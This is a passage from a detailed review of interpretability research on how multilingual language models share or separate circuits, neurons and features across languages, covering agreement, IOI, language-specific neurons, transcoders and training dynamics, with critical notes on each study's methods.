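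Gidi and colleagues locate heads that matter in both languages but don't compare their signals. Boguraev and colleagues show that a model responds to the same direction in both languages, but not which heads write it. A model could have separate agreement heads for each language that write along the same direction, or shared heads that write along different ones. To connect the two results, researchers could test whether the heads that matter in many languages also write the direction that transfers. Ferrando and Costa-jussà came close to doing this for a single head in English and Spanish.

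Gidi and colleagues include contrasts of person as well as number, and four of their conjugating languages (Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish) are not Indo-European. Boguraev and colleagues tested number in twelve languages, all Indo-European, but they also found transfer in a pronoun test across languages that include Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so transfer is not limited to one family or script.

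### Does grammatical similarity predict sharing?

Both studies find that grammar affects how much languages share, but they compare grammars differently. Gidi and colleagues divide languages by one property, whether the verb changes with its subject. Boguraev and colleagues use a graded distance based on many syntactic features, most of which are unrelated to agreement.

They fitted a regression that predicted each transfer score from this distance and the size of the model. It also accounted for differences in how effective each language's directions were and how easily each language was influenced. Greater distance predicted weaker transfer at every position and in every construction. For number agreement, an increase of one standard deviation in distance lowered the predicted score by 0.43 to 0.58. The largest drop was 1.04, for filler–gap sentences, but scores within a language were also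 much higher for those sentences, so the proportional loss may not be larger. The researchers don't say whether they excluded tests of a language on itself. These pairs have a distance of zero and would normally have high scores, so including them would exaggerate the effect of distance.

Language family was a less consistent predictor. Transfer within a family was often higher than transfer overall, but the difference was significant only at some positions for number and gender, and at no position for filler–gap sentences. When the researchers grouped languages by their patterns of transfer, the groups did not match families neatly. The graded distance seems to capture something that family membership misses, though it is not clear what. This distance correlates with shared vocabulary and with overlap in the tokenizer's output between languages, and the study had too little data to separate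 these influences.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a similar trend in Gemma-3-4B. Across 1,586 pairs drawn from 57 languages, syntactically similar languages shared more of the residual-stream entries that responded to number agreement. For part of their data, they also estimated the highest overlap to expect by splitting the sentences for each grammatical phenomenon in half and selecting entries from each half separately. The two selections overlapped by 83% on average in English, 66% in Russian and 82% in Chinese. Between languages, the overlap for agreement was only 10% for Russian and English and 2% for Chinese and English, which is too low to be explained by unstable measurements.

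A difference in grammar could explain the result for Chinese. Chinese has no subject–verb agreement, so the Chinese sentences tested whether a classifier (a word that comes between a number and a noun) fitted its noun, and whether pronouns matched the words they referred to. The 10% for Russian is also an average over different types of agreement, which share only some of their entries even within English. So these percentages can't measure how far the model shares a single operation across languages, such as matching a verb to its subject.

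Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, gives reasons for caution about all such trends. In XGLM-1.7B, he trained a probe in each of seventeen languages to distinguish correct subject–verb agreement from errors, then applied it to the other languages. Accuracy fell with syntactic distance (correlation −0.66). But the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five languages most distant from the rest, did no better than chance even in their own languages, so they can't show whether those languages share a signal with the others.

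Without those four languages, the correlation weakened to −0.47, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.18. Removing them also narrows the range of distances, which can weaken a correlation by itself. Rahbar concludes that he can't tell from his data whether sharing really declines or the probes just get worse. The same problem could affect Gidi and colleagues' comparison with Swedish and Chinese, because the measurement may work less well for the languages expected to differ.

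Rahbar also added each language's probe direction to the model's residual stream while it read another language. For all seventeen source languages, this strengthened the model's preference for the grammatical sentence more, on average, than adding a random direction did. The advantage seemed to shrink as the distance between the languages grew, with a p-value of 0.0006 in a test that treated the 272 ordered pairs as independent. When Rahbar shuffled the seventeen languages instead, the p-value rose to 0.155. The experiment supports sharing across languages but gives no clear evidence that this sharing declines with distance.

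This doesn't directly contradict the regression of Boguraev and colleagues, because their directions encode a feature such as number, while Rahbar's encode whether the agreement is correct. Their regression also adjusts for how well each language works as a source and as a target, which partly addresses both of his concerns. Their comparisons with the controls are harder to interpret. Some p-values are below 10⁻⁵⁰, which twelve languages could hardly yield if the test accounted for each language appearing in many pairs.

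Some languages may share more with other languages because they resemble many of them. In mGPT, languages whose directions worked well in other languages also tended to respond well to directions from other languages, and these "hubs" were generally close to the others in syntax. The correlation between being a hub and being syntactically close to the other languages was 0.59 for number, 0.85 for gender and 0.75 for filler–gap sentences. The amount of training text was a weak predictor for number and filler–gap sentences, but for gender its correlation was 0.72, nearly as high as for syntax. Boguraev and colleagues treat these correlations as suggestive because they had only seven to thirteen languages per construction.

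Choosing languages more carefully would help more than adding more of them. Three of the four non-conjugating languages that Gidi and colleagues studied are Scandinavian, so the effect of lacking agreement is hard to separate from the effect of ancestry. Icelandic could help, because it is closely related to Danish, Norwegian and Swedish but its verbs conjugate. If sharing depends on the grammatical operation, Icelandic's agreement heads should resemble those of Spanish or Finnish more than those of Swedish. Gidi and colleagues include Icelandic in their conjugating group, but they report similarities between individual languages only within that group, so they give no figure for Icelandic and Swedish.

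## Components that serve only some languages

Patching can't easily show whether a model lacks an agreement circuit in languages like Swedish and Chinese, because there is so little for patching to recover in those languages. Removing components partly avoids this problem. If a model needs a component in English but not in Chinese, removing it should harm only the English answers. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the past tense, which English verbs mark and Chinese verbs don't.

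### Changing a verb and repeating it

The English task, which also served as the control for IOI, is to continue prompts like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" with "walked". The Chinese prompts are direct translations, but the right answer repeats the verb unchanged. The model therefore has to retrieve the verb in both languages but change it only in English.

Zhang and colleagues used 62 regular English verbs and their Chinese translations, all single tokens. They switched from BLOOM to Qwen2-0.5B-instruct because BLOOM's top answer was right for only 12.9% of the Chinese prompts. Qwen's was right for about 26%, which is still low. In English, Qwen's top answer was right for 58% of the prompts, and it assigned the past form a higher probability than the present form for 97%.

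Some early-layer heads were often active in both languages, but the two tasks shared far fewer heads in the later layers. In layers 19 and 20, hardly any heads were often active on the Chinese prompts.

### Copy heads and past-tense heads

Path patching on the English prompts gave the largest effects for two heads in layer 19, 19.4 and 19.5. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the heads' output by the unembedding matrix to see which words it promotes. The highest-scoring words were mostly ones like "was" and "were" and past forms of verbs unrelated to the prompt. These past-tense heads therefore promote past forms in general rather than a particular verb.

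Path patching compares prompts that contain the same verb in different tenses, so it is not good at finding heads that supply the verb itself. To find those, the researchers looked for heads whose output raised the verb's score in either tense. The main ones were 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13. The researchers call these copy heads, although they also promote other forms of the verb, words with similar spellings, synonyms and antonyms.

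They then set the output of each group of heads to zero and measured how far verbs moved in the ranking of all possible next tokens:

| Heads removed | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Copy heads (21.3, 21.4, 21.13) | Past forms fall 142 places, present forms 221 | Verbs fall 202 places |
| Past-tense heads (19.4, 19.5) | Right verb hardly moves, present forms rise 83 places | Right verb rises 5 places |

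Removing the copy heads did similar damage in both languages, which suggests that Qwen relies on them in both. But a few prompts can account for an average change in rank. If three of the 62 verbs fell 4,000 places each and the others didn't move, the average fall would still be 194 places. Zhang and colleagues also don't report what happens when they remove other heads from the same layer.

The past-tense heads are described as crucial in English, but removing them hardly affected the model's prediction of the correct verb. The main change was that present-tense verbs became the second most probable answer. The heads seem to make the present form less likely, while other components also favour the past form.

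The past-tense heads' top tokens also include Chinese verbs with the suffix 了 (le), which marks a completed action, and the heads still write past-tense content when the prompt is Chinese. Promoting forms with 了 doesn't help in this experiment because the correct Chinese answer is the bare verb. A Chinese task that requires 了 would test whether these heads serve English in particular or any language that marks completed events.

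### Removing the last MLPs

Earlier research on the past tense had found that the past form of a verb overtakes the present form in the last few MLPs. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed Qwen's MLPs from layer 20 onwards:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English: top answer is right | 58.06% (36 of 62) | 17.74% (11 of 62) |
| Chinese: top answer is right | 25.81% (16 of 62) | 24.19% (15 of 62) |
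| English: past form beats present form | 97.44% | 47.44% |

Without these MLPs, Qwen chose between past and present forms in English no better than chance. In one example, the right answer "visited" dropped one place, while words like "visit" and "visits" rose, as did two Chinese words for "visit". The copy heads promote the same kinds of words. Qwen apparently still retrieves the verb's meaning without the last MLPs, but no longer reliably selects the right form.

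Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The conference version gives the Chinese starting rate as 25.81%, 25.08% and 25.9% in different places. Only 25.81% matches a whole number of verbs out of 62, so 25.08% is probably a misprint. The rates in the last row match 76 and 37 verbs out of 78, not whole numbers out of 62, so they may come from a larger set. The paper also gives the removed layers as both 20–24 and 20–23, but Qwen's 24 layers are numbered from 0, so the last is 23. These inconsistencies don't change the overall result.

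The low starting rate in Chinese is a bigger concern than the small number of verbs. Qwen's top answer was already wrong for 46 of the 62 Chinese prompts, so the measure couldn't show any further damage on those. The average change in rank, which Zhang and colleagues report for the heads, would have used every prompt. The small number of verbs matters less because the difference between the languages is large. If the same share of right answers had been lost in Chinese as in English, only about five of the 16 would have remained, instead of 15.

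Without minimal pairs in Chinese, path patching was possible only in English, so it might have missed heads that matter only in Chinese.

The hardest problem is that the Chinese task is plain copying. The experiment compares changing a word with repeating one as much as it compares English with Chinese, and the late MLPs might matter for any answer that isn't already in the prompt. Two controls would help to separate these explanations:

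- an English prompt that only requires repetition, such as "Yesterday I walked. Yesterday Mary also"
- a Chinese prompt that requires the model to change a word

If removing the MLPs harmed the Chinese control but not the English one, the MLPs would serve an operation rather than a language. That would fit Gidi and colleagues' finding that sharing depends on whether languages require the same grammatical operation.

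### A neuron for plural verbs outside English

In the past-tense experiment, the components that differed between the languages were near the end of the model. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found something similar for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B. Head L13H7 supplies a grammatical number signal in both English and Spanish, but MLP17 contributes more to the answer in Spanish than in English. One neuron in MLP17, neuron 1138, promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English.

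The neuron takes two readings of the residual stream. When the subject is plural, attention head L13H7 raises the first reading and pushes the second below zero, so the neuron's value is negative. When the subject is singular, the head pushes the first reading below zero, which keeps the neuron off. Neuron 2069 in MLP13, by contrast, is active in both cases.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà list 13 tokens that neuron 1138 promotes most. Six are Italian (such as "avevano"), four are Spanish (such as "continúan"), two are Portuguese and one, "ont", is probably French. The neuron therefore promotes Romance-language tokens in general rather than Spanish ones in particular.

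This suggests that a shared signal can feed a component that serves only some languages. However, L13H7 writes a similar signal for English plurals, which should push the neuron in the same direction. Something else in the residual stream may keep the neuron off in English, or it may be active there without much effect on English verbs. Removing the neuron would show whether Spanish plurals depend on it and English ones don't, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà don't report doing this.

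### A circuit for antonyms in three languages

In 2025, Anthropic described a circuit with both shared and language-specific parts. Its researchers asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. To trace the computation, they replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute network of more interpretable features, then estimated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer.

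The main steps were similar in all three languages:

1. Features specific to one language respond to cues such as an opening quotation mark in a French text.
2. Shared features for smallness and for antonyms activate shared features for "large".
3. The "large" features and the language features together produce "large", "grand" or "大".

The researchers tested this account by replacing one part at a time:

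| Part | Original features | Replacement | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Word | "Small" | "Hot", from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | The prompt's language | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

The first two replacements are evidence of transfer, because features taken from English prompts also worked in French and Chinese. The third shows that the output language can change while the rest of the task stays the same.

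The circuits were not identical. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified circuits for all three. The replacement synonym features also had to be about four times as active as on an ordinary synonym prompt before the answer changed, but this threshold was similar in every language.

The method also doesn't trace how features change where attention heads attend, though the antonym features seem to affect "large" partly in this way. The experiment therefore can't show whether the three languages use the same heads, which is what the studies of IOI and agreement measured.

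Three prompts about one word also can't show how common such circuits are. For a broader measure, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the features active in each version. They did the same with unrelated paragraphs for comparison. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to a language, while those in the middle were more often shared. But a feature counted as shared if it was active anywhere in both versions, even if it had no effect on the model's output.

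### Finding neurons specific to a language

Researchers had already found language-specific components by looking at ordinary text instead of a particular task. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examined MLP neurons in LLaMA-2 and BLOOM and concluded that a model's ability in a given language depends mainly on a small set of neurons, most of them in the first and last layers. Switching such neurons on or off could also change the language the model wrote in.

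They identified the neurons with a measure called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). It starts with the share of tokens in each language for which a neuron's activation is above 0. Dividing these shares by their sum gives proportions, pₖ, that add up to 1, and the score is their entropy:

LAPE = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The score is high when a neuron is about equally active in every language and low when its activity is concentrated in one or two. Here are four invented neurons:

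| Neuron | English | Spanish | Chinese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 57% | 63% | 1.10 |
| B | 2% | 3% | 45% | 0.39 |
| C | 2% | 49% | 49% | 0.78 |
| D | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.9% | 0.39 |

Neuron A serves all three languages, while neuron B serves only Chinese. Neuron D has the same score as B but is almost never active. Tang and colleagues excluded neurons like D by also requiring a minimum level of activity in the language. Neuron C has a fairly low score even though it serves more than one language.

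*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds. One threshold sets the fraction of neurons to keep, starting with the lowest scores. The method will therefore label some neurons language-specific in almost any model, and the researcher's choice of threshold largely determines how many. Switching the neurons off is a better test of whether a language depends on them.

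A neuron can also seem specific to the Chinese language because it responds to Chinese characters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies LAPE to neurons and sparse-autoencoder features. As its title indicates, it argues that models encode script more than linguistic structure. Comparing languages with the same alphabet, such as Spanish and Portuguese, reduces this problem.

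### Features specific to a language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for language-specific features instead of neurons, which are harder to interpret. They used existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and translations of the same sentences into ten languages. Their score for a feature was its average activation in one language minus its average in the other nine:

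ν = average in this language − average in the other languages

In most languages, the top feature scored much higher than the next few. In layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, feature 13788 was highly active in Chinese and barely active in other languages.

A feature with a high ν may still serve more than one language, because ν is the difference between the feature's average activation in one language and its average in the others, not the ratio. A feature that averages 90 in French and 50 in other languages would score 40, while one that averages 40 in French and 2 in other languages would score 38. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

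These features respond to context as well as to individual words. Deng and colleagues wrote Spanish sentences that ended in a French or Korean noun. The Spanish context made the Spanish features more active, and the French or Korean features less active, than when the noun appeared alone. The effect was larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. A feature that only recognised Spanish words or a particular script would not behave like this.

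To find out whether the model uses the features, Deng and colleagues removed them from the residual stream, x:

new x = x − (x · d) d

Here, d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The subtraction removes everything the stream contains along that direction. Removing the top two features for a language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but affected its predictions in other languages much less. In some layers, removing both French features worsened French predictions more than the two separate removals combined. Spanish predictions also got worse in some layers, probably because Spanish shared one of the features, but Japanese predictions hardly changed.

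This is good evidence that the model relies on the features more for some languages than for others. But the test measured next-token prediction on ordinary text, so it doesn't show which tasks depend on the features. Removing a French feature could make French verbs less probable without affecting how the model makes them agree with their subjects.

Deng and colleagues also used the features to help switch the language in which a model continued a text. They added a steering vector, which represents the average difference between two languages, only at tokens where the features for the original language were active. The output was in the intended language 72–97% of the time, depending on the model and the language. Because the vectors did the switching and the features only determined where to apply them, this result mainly shows that the features are good at detecting a language.

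Patching between two French prompts can easily miss features specific to French, because they are about equally active in both prompts. Circuits found this way for French and English would both leave out their language-specific features, so the circuits could look more alike than the full computations are.

### Is the shared middle English?

The shared features in the middle of a model might represent concepts without favouring any language, or the model might effectively translate other languages into English. Wendler and colleagues' *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) is the best-known source for the English view. As Ferrando and Costa-jussà summarise it, researchers can read the English version of the next word from a model's middle layers while it processes text in another language. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues go further in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024),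 proposing that models convert a question into English, work on it in English, and convert the answer back.

Wendler and colleagues got their evidence from the "logit lens", which multiplies the residual stream in a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. Deng and colleagues consider this method unreliable except in the last few layers, because the stream's contents are distributed differently from layer to layer.

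Even an accurate reading could have two explanations. Suppose that a model has to produce the French word for "flower":

| Source | Logit of "flower" | Logit of "fleur" |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream in the middle layers | 4 | 3 |
| Added by later components | 0 | 5 |
| Final score | 4 | 8 |

The logit lens would show "flower" as the top word in the middle layers. The model might have translated the concept into English, or it might have a shared representation of flowers that happens to lie slightly closer to the English word than to the French one.

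Changing the representation provides better evidence than reading it. Dumas and colleagues used activation patching in *How do llamas process multilingual text?* (2024), and Ferrando and Costa-jussà cite their results as evidence that models represent concepts separately from any particular language. Anthropic's experiment also supports this, because its researchers could change the word and the output language independently.

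Anthropic's researchers found that the shared "large" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the scores of English words more directly than those of French or Chinese words, which depended more on additional features for output in a particular language. They conclude that the middle features are multilingual but that English is the default output.

For circuits, the dispute is mostly about the later layers. Under both views, English and French prompts should use many of the same components in the middle layers. If those layers represent the result in English, French needs additional components to turn it into French words, whereas if the representation is language-neutral, English should also need its own output components.

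The two neurons in Gemma 2B fit Anthropic's intermediate position. Neuron 2069 supports the right verb in both English and Spanish, although its top plural tokens are all English, and neuron 1138 adds support for plurals in other languages. But two neurons are too few to show a general pattern, especially since Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not search systematically for neurons that serve only English.

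The role of English may also differ between models. When Zhang and colleagues removed the last MLPs from Qwen, whose developers focused on both English and Chinese, Chinese words for "visit" ranked higher even though the prompt was in English. Deng and colleagues cite a similar finding by Zhong and colleagues (2024) that models with additional training on Japanese used both Japanese and English in their middle layers.

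## Separately trained models, training data and the growth of sharing

A multilingual model could use the same heads for two languages because any transformer tends to learn the same solution to the task, or because training on both languages pushes the model to reuse its weights. Comparing models that each learn only one language helps separate these explanations, because nothing in their training rewards sharing.

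### An English model and a Chinese model

Zhang and colleagues found that BLOOM uses mostly shared heads for indirect object identification (IOI) across languages. They also compared two separately trained models on this task. They used GPT-2 Small, which was trained on English text, and a distilled version of the Chinese model CPM-Generate, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate it. GPT-2 Small and the distilled model have the same architecture and number of parameters.

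Path patching revealed nearly the same sequence of roles in GPT-2 and CPM, with duplicate-token and induction heads followed by S-inhibition heads and then name movers. When the researchers removed CPM's head 7.0, which they had identified as an S-inhibition head, the name movers began to promote both names instead of favouring the correct one. This is the expected result if the head does the job that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2.

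Because GPT-2 and CPM were trained separately, researchers can compare only the roles their heads play. Head numbers don't correspond between the models. Two models that start from different random weights also generally store the same content in different directions in the residual stream, so a cosine between a GPT-2 signal and a CPM signal would be meaningless. Researchers can't test transfer by running the English circuit on Chinese prompts either, because GPT-2 never learned the task in Chinese.

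The models also differ in how well they do the task:

| Measure | GPT-2 Small (English) | Distilled CPM (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Right name beats repeated name | 99.5% | 84.5% |
| Right name is the top answer | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Right name is the top answer, names swapped | 95.5% | 73.0% |

Most of the 40-point gap in top answers comes from prompts where CPM scored the right name above the repeated one but scored some third token above both. This happened in 27% of prompts for CPM (84.5 − 57.5) and only 2% for GPT-2. CPM therefore often fails to predict a name at all. Patching that compares the scores of two names can't show why, because it misses the components that make a name likely. Those components could be quite different in the two models.

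Zhang and colleagues also don't report the faithfulness of the CPM circuit. They searched for roles already known from GPT-2, so CPM may have other important heads that fit none of those roles.

### Negative heads and copy suppression

Zhang and colleagues report only one difference, which is in the heads that lower a name's score. GPT-2 has negative name-mover heads, which make the right name less likely. CPM has none, but its head 11.2 lowers the score of the repeated name. The researchers call it a copy-suppression head and describe it as reading directly from the duplicate-token heads, without the S-inhibition heads in between.

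The contrast may be smaller than it sounds, because the term "copy suppression" comes from McDougall and colleagues' *Copy Suppression* (2023), which explains one of the negative IOI heads in GPT-2 Small. According to the paper, when earlier components have already raised the score of a word from the prompt as the next word, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. In IOI, the name movers raise the score of "Mary", so the head lowers it. This looks like a flaw in this task, but in ordinary text it could keep the model from repeating earlier words too readily.

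The same rule could produce the opposite result in CPM. If CPM's earlier layers gave the repeated name a high score, a copy-suppression head would lower that name instead, which would help the model. This is plausible because CPM wrongly prefers the repeated name in about 15% of prompts. One of its name movers, head 11.7, copies both names, but it can't be the source of the prediction being suppressed because it is in the same layer as the suppression head, and heads in one layer run in parallel. The prediction would have to come from an earlier layer.

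Researchers could settle this by strengthening the prediction of the right name just before CPM's last layer. If head 11.2 then lowered that prediction, it would be following the same rule as the GPT-2 head. If it kept lowering the prediction of the repeated name, it would be responding to the repetition, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

In either case, the difference is poor evidence for an effect of language. Zhang and colleagues cite McDougall and colleagues for finding copy-suppression heads in Pythia, an English model. If models trained on English can have such heads, CPM's head may have nothing to do with Chinese.

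### What one pair of models can show

The comparison shows that two languages can end up with similar IOI circuits without joint training, but not that every model will learn this circuit. GPT-2 and CPM share an architecture and the goal of predicting the next token (though CPM learned partly by imitation), and either the architecture or the goal could favour the same solution. A model of a different size or design might solve the task another way.

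IOI is also a task for which separately trained models are especially likely to learn the same circuit. The circuit mostly combines general-purpose heads, such as those that detect repeated words, which help to predict ordinary text in any language. Models might be less likely to learn the same circuit for a task that depends on the details of one language's grammar.

A stronger test would compare several English models with several Chinese ones, all trained in the same way from different random weights. If two English models matched in eight roles out of ten on average, and an English and a Chinese model also matched in eight, the language would make no visible difference. It would make one if the English and Chinese models matched in only five. With only one model per language, any difference could come from the language, the text, the distillation or the random starting weights.

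### Varying the mix of languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own multilingual models to test whether sharing depends on one language being dominant. They used English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varied the English share of the training text from 90% to 20%. The other four languages divided the rest equally, so each made up only 2.5% of the most English-heavy mixture. They trained four 12-layer models on web text and four 4-layer models on simple stories. All eight used a tokenizer built from equal amounts of each language, so that it wouldn't add its own bias.

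A cross-layer transcoder is a substitute for a model's MLPs, of the kind that Anthropic used to trace antonyms in Claude. At each layer, it reads the same input as the MLP, h, and turns it into a long list of features, z:

z = ReLU(E h + b)

ReLU sets negative values to 0, and training pushes most of the others to 0 as well, so only a few features are active on any token. The transcoder then approximates each MLP's output with features from that layer and all earlier ones:

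output of the MLP in layer 3 ≈ D₁ z₁ + D₂ z₂ + D₃ z₃ + constant

Each D is a separate matrix that determines what one layer's features contribute to layer 3. A feature can contribute directly to many later layers, so it doesn't have to reappear at every step, which makes the circuits much easier to read.

Harrasse and colleagues scored how multilingual each feature was by the entropy of its activity across the five languages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. LAPE scores neurons in much the same way, but without the rescaling. A feature active only in French scores 0, one equally active in only French and German scores ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1.

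In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. This held for every mixture and for the existing model Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers then trained a model without English, on equal parts of the other four languages. Its scores followed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. A model can therefore develop shared middle layers without any English in its training data.

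Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space an architectural property. The evidence for this is weaker, because they varied the data much more than the architecture. The 4-layer models had similar scores in all layers, which suggests that the pattern needs a minimum depth. But they also trained these models on simpler text, so depth may not be the only reason.

A feature can also score high without representing shared meaning. Numerals and punctuation occur in all five languages, so a feature for commas would count as highly multilingual. The researchers also traced circuits for specific prompts, such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four". The middle layers contained groups of features active in several languages, in line with the scores. Circuits for predicting determiners, words such as "the", stayed largely specific to one language. Circuits for grammatical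 words may therefore overlap less across languages than circuits for words with a clear meaning, although a handful of examples can't establish this.

The mix of languages in the training data did affect some details. As the English share rose, the overlap between English and the other languages in features tied to particular languages grew from 77% to 84%. The dominant language also had fewer features active on most of its tokens, which fits Anthropic's view that English is a default output and needs less explicit marking.

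### Changing the output language

In the last layers, a few features were active on 50–100% of tokens in one language. Harrasse and colleagues tested whether these features determine the output language. They set the late features of one language to 0 and added those of another, copying the activations from a translation of the prompt. This moved the right word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking.

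Making that word the top answer usually required further steps, such as changing more features or trying different strengths. So the late features are an important part of what selects the language, but probably not all of it. The experiment still supports the division of labour that Anthropic found, since the researchers could change the language while the answer's meaning stayed roughly the same.

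As with Anthropic's method, the circuits consist of MLP features, so they don't show whether the languages also use the same attention heads.

### Shared concepts during training

Researchers need checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, to tell whether languages share components from the start or only later. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed BLOOM-560M from training step 1,000 to step 400,000.

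They chose 200 concepts, each a word meaning such as "earthquake", and collected English sentences with and without each one. They used a translation model to translate the sentences into the other languages. They measured how well each MLP neuron's activation separated the sentences with a concept from those without it, then compared these scores between languages for each concept.

The agreement between languages was fairly weak at step 1,000 and much stronger by step 400,000. At the end, two languages shared on average roughly 83 of their 500 best neurons for a concept, while random sets of 500 would have only a few in common. Most of the sharing was in layers 10 to 17 of 24, where it also grew most clearly.

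Some of this agreement could come from surface similarities. A translated sentence often contains the same names and numbers as the original, and languages in the Latin alphabet agreed more with one another than with other languages. But the test sentences were the same at every checkpoint, so their similarities alone can't explain why agreement grew.

Noise is another possible explanation. A poorly trained model has few good concept neurons, and a ranking of poor ones would differ between languages by chance. A steering experiment makes this less likely. The researchers took the 500 best neurons for a concept in Spanish, set each to its typical value for that concept, and let the model write without a prompt. By step 10,000, the neurons for "earthquake" already produced text about earthquakes, mostly in Spanish. By step 400,000, the text was still about earthquakes but mostly in English.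 The early neurons therefore worked, but what they encoded was tied to Spanish in a way that had largely disappeared in the later ones.

The change was uneven across languages. Neurons found with Swahili sentences never led to Swahili text, and the model usually wrote in English or Chinese, the two most common languages in its training data. With no prompt to set the language, the model may simply have written in the languages it had seen most, so its output doesn't show that the concept itself was stored in English.

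### Agreement heads during training

Word meanings might become shared across languages without grammar doing so. In their main experiment, Gidi and colleagues found partly shared agreement heads in 29 languages. They then repeated their patching on eight checkpoints of BLOOM-1b7, between steps 1,000 and 300,000. The similarity between languages tended to increase over training, whether they measured the contrast between two verb forms or only the score of the correct one, though the trend for the contrast was noisier. Similarity rose sharply and then levelled off for some pairs of languages, and rose more slowly for others.

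The text doesn't give the values, and part of the increase in sharing could come from better measurements later in training. Early in training, a model knows little about verb endings, so there is little for patching to recover. As in the comparison with Swedish and Chinese, noisy head scores could then make the languages' circuits look less similar than they are.

Some evidence also suggests that sharing can begin quickly. In *Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied structural priming, in which a sentence with a certain structure makes the same structure more likely in the next sentence. In a Dutch–English model, priming from one language to the other appeared after less than a million tokens of the second language, a tiny amount by the standards of language models. The effect shows that some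 grammatical information crosses between the languages, but not which components carry it, so the circuits could still keep converging for much longer.

### Model size and instruction tuning

Riemenschneider and Frank explain the growth of sharing as compression. A model has limited room, and one representation of a concept such as earthquakes takes less space than a separate one for each language. If so, smaller models should share more, because they have less room.

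Gidi and colleagues found that sharing between languages for grammatical agreement doesn't consistently increase with model size. They compared models of different sizes within the same families, including five sizes of BLOOM (560 million to 7.1 billion parameters) and three of Qwen2. In some families, languages became more similar as the models grew. In others, similarity levelled off or hardly changed. Accuracy didn't explain the pattern either, since languages on which a model did equally well could differ in how much they shared.

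This doesn't isolate the effect of compression. Larger models have more heads, and heads that do nothing in either language raise the Pearson correlation, which could hide a decline in sharing. Gidi and colleagues also measured attention heads, whereas Riemenschneider and Frank measured MLP neurons. They saw the same trends over training in BLOOM-7B1 as in the much smaller BLOOM-560M, but didn't vary model capacity alone. Compression therefore remains a plausible explanation, but none of these studies tested it separately from other factors.

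Gidi and colleagues compared five pairs of models with and without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, and found only small increases and decreases in similarity. The sharing thus seems to come from the original training on text.

### Learning one language before another

The order in which a model is trained on its languages may matter, as well as the amount of text. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small bilingual models for 64,000 steps each, with English as the second language and one of 15 others as the first. They introduced English at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps, and continued training on the first language alongside it. They removed sentences that mixed languages, because these would give the model direct clues about which words correspond.

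In each model, the researchers picked out the 5% of units that most reliably responded more to grammatical English sentences than to ungrammatical ones. They then counted how many of these units were the same in models with different first languages. If learning German first and learning French first have similar effects on how a model handles English, a German–English and a French–English model should share more of these units than a German–English and a Japanese–English model.

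When training on both languages started together, the number of English grammar units two models shared had almost no correlation with the syntactic distance between their first languages. When training on English started later, the correlation was between −0.23 and −0.26, so models with more similar first languages shared slightly more of these units. The correlation reached −0.37 when each English sentence followed its translation into the first language and training on English started latest. Models trained only on English showed no significant correlation.

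These correlations are modest, and the 105 pairs come from only 15 languages. Comparing units by number across separate models makes sense only if the models began with the same random weights. Issam and colleagues describe their models as independently initialised, but they correct for chance overlap using untrained models that had identical seeds. A comparison that doesn't depend on how the units are numbered would make the result more convincing.

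### Why corresponding meanings line up

None of these experiments shows how a model could learn that "dos" corresponds to "two". Shared words, translations and texts that mix languages all provide clues, and natural training data contains all three. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) removed all of these clues by replacing language with arithmetic.

Researchers trained small one-layer transformers on two artificial "languages", each with its own tokens for the numbers 0 to 112. In the simplest version, both languages expressed addition modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112. The two languages never appeared together in training, so the only clue to which tokens matched was the structure of arithmetic.

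Addition doesn't provide enough structure for this. On a smaller circle with only the numbers 0 to 4, 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 4 = 2. Now double every number, again going round the circle, so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 4, 3 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 3. The two sums turn into 2 + 4 = 1 and 1 + 3 = 4, which are also correct. A model that sees only sums therefore can't tell whether a token in the second language means 1 or 2. More generally, a relabelling keeps every sum correct if it has this form:

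- inputs: x → kx + d
- answers: x → kx + 2d

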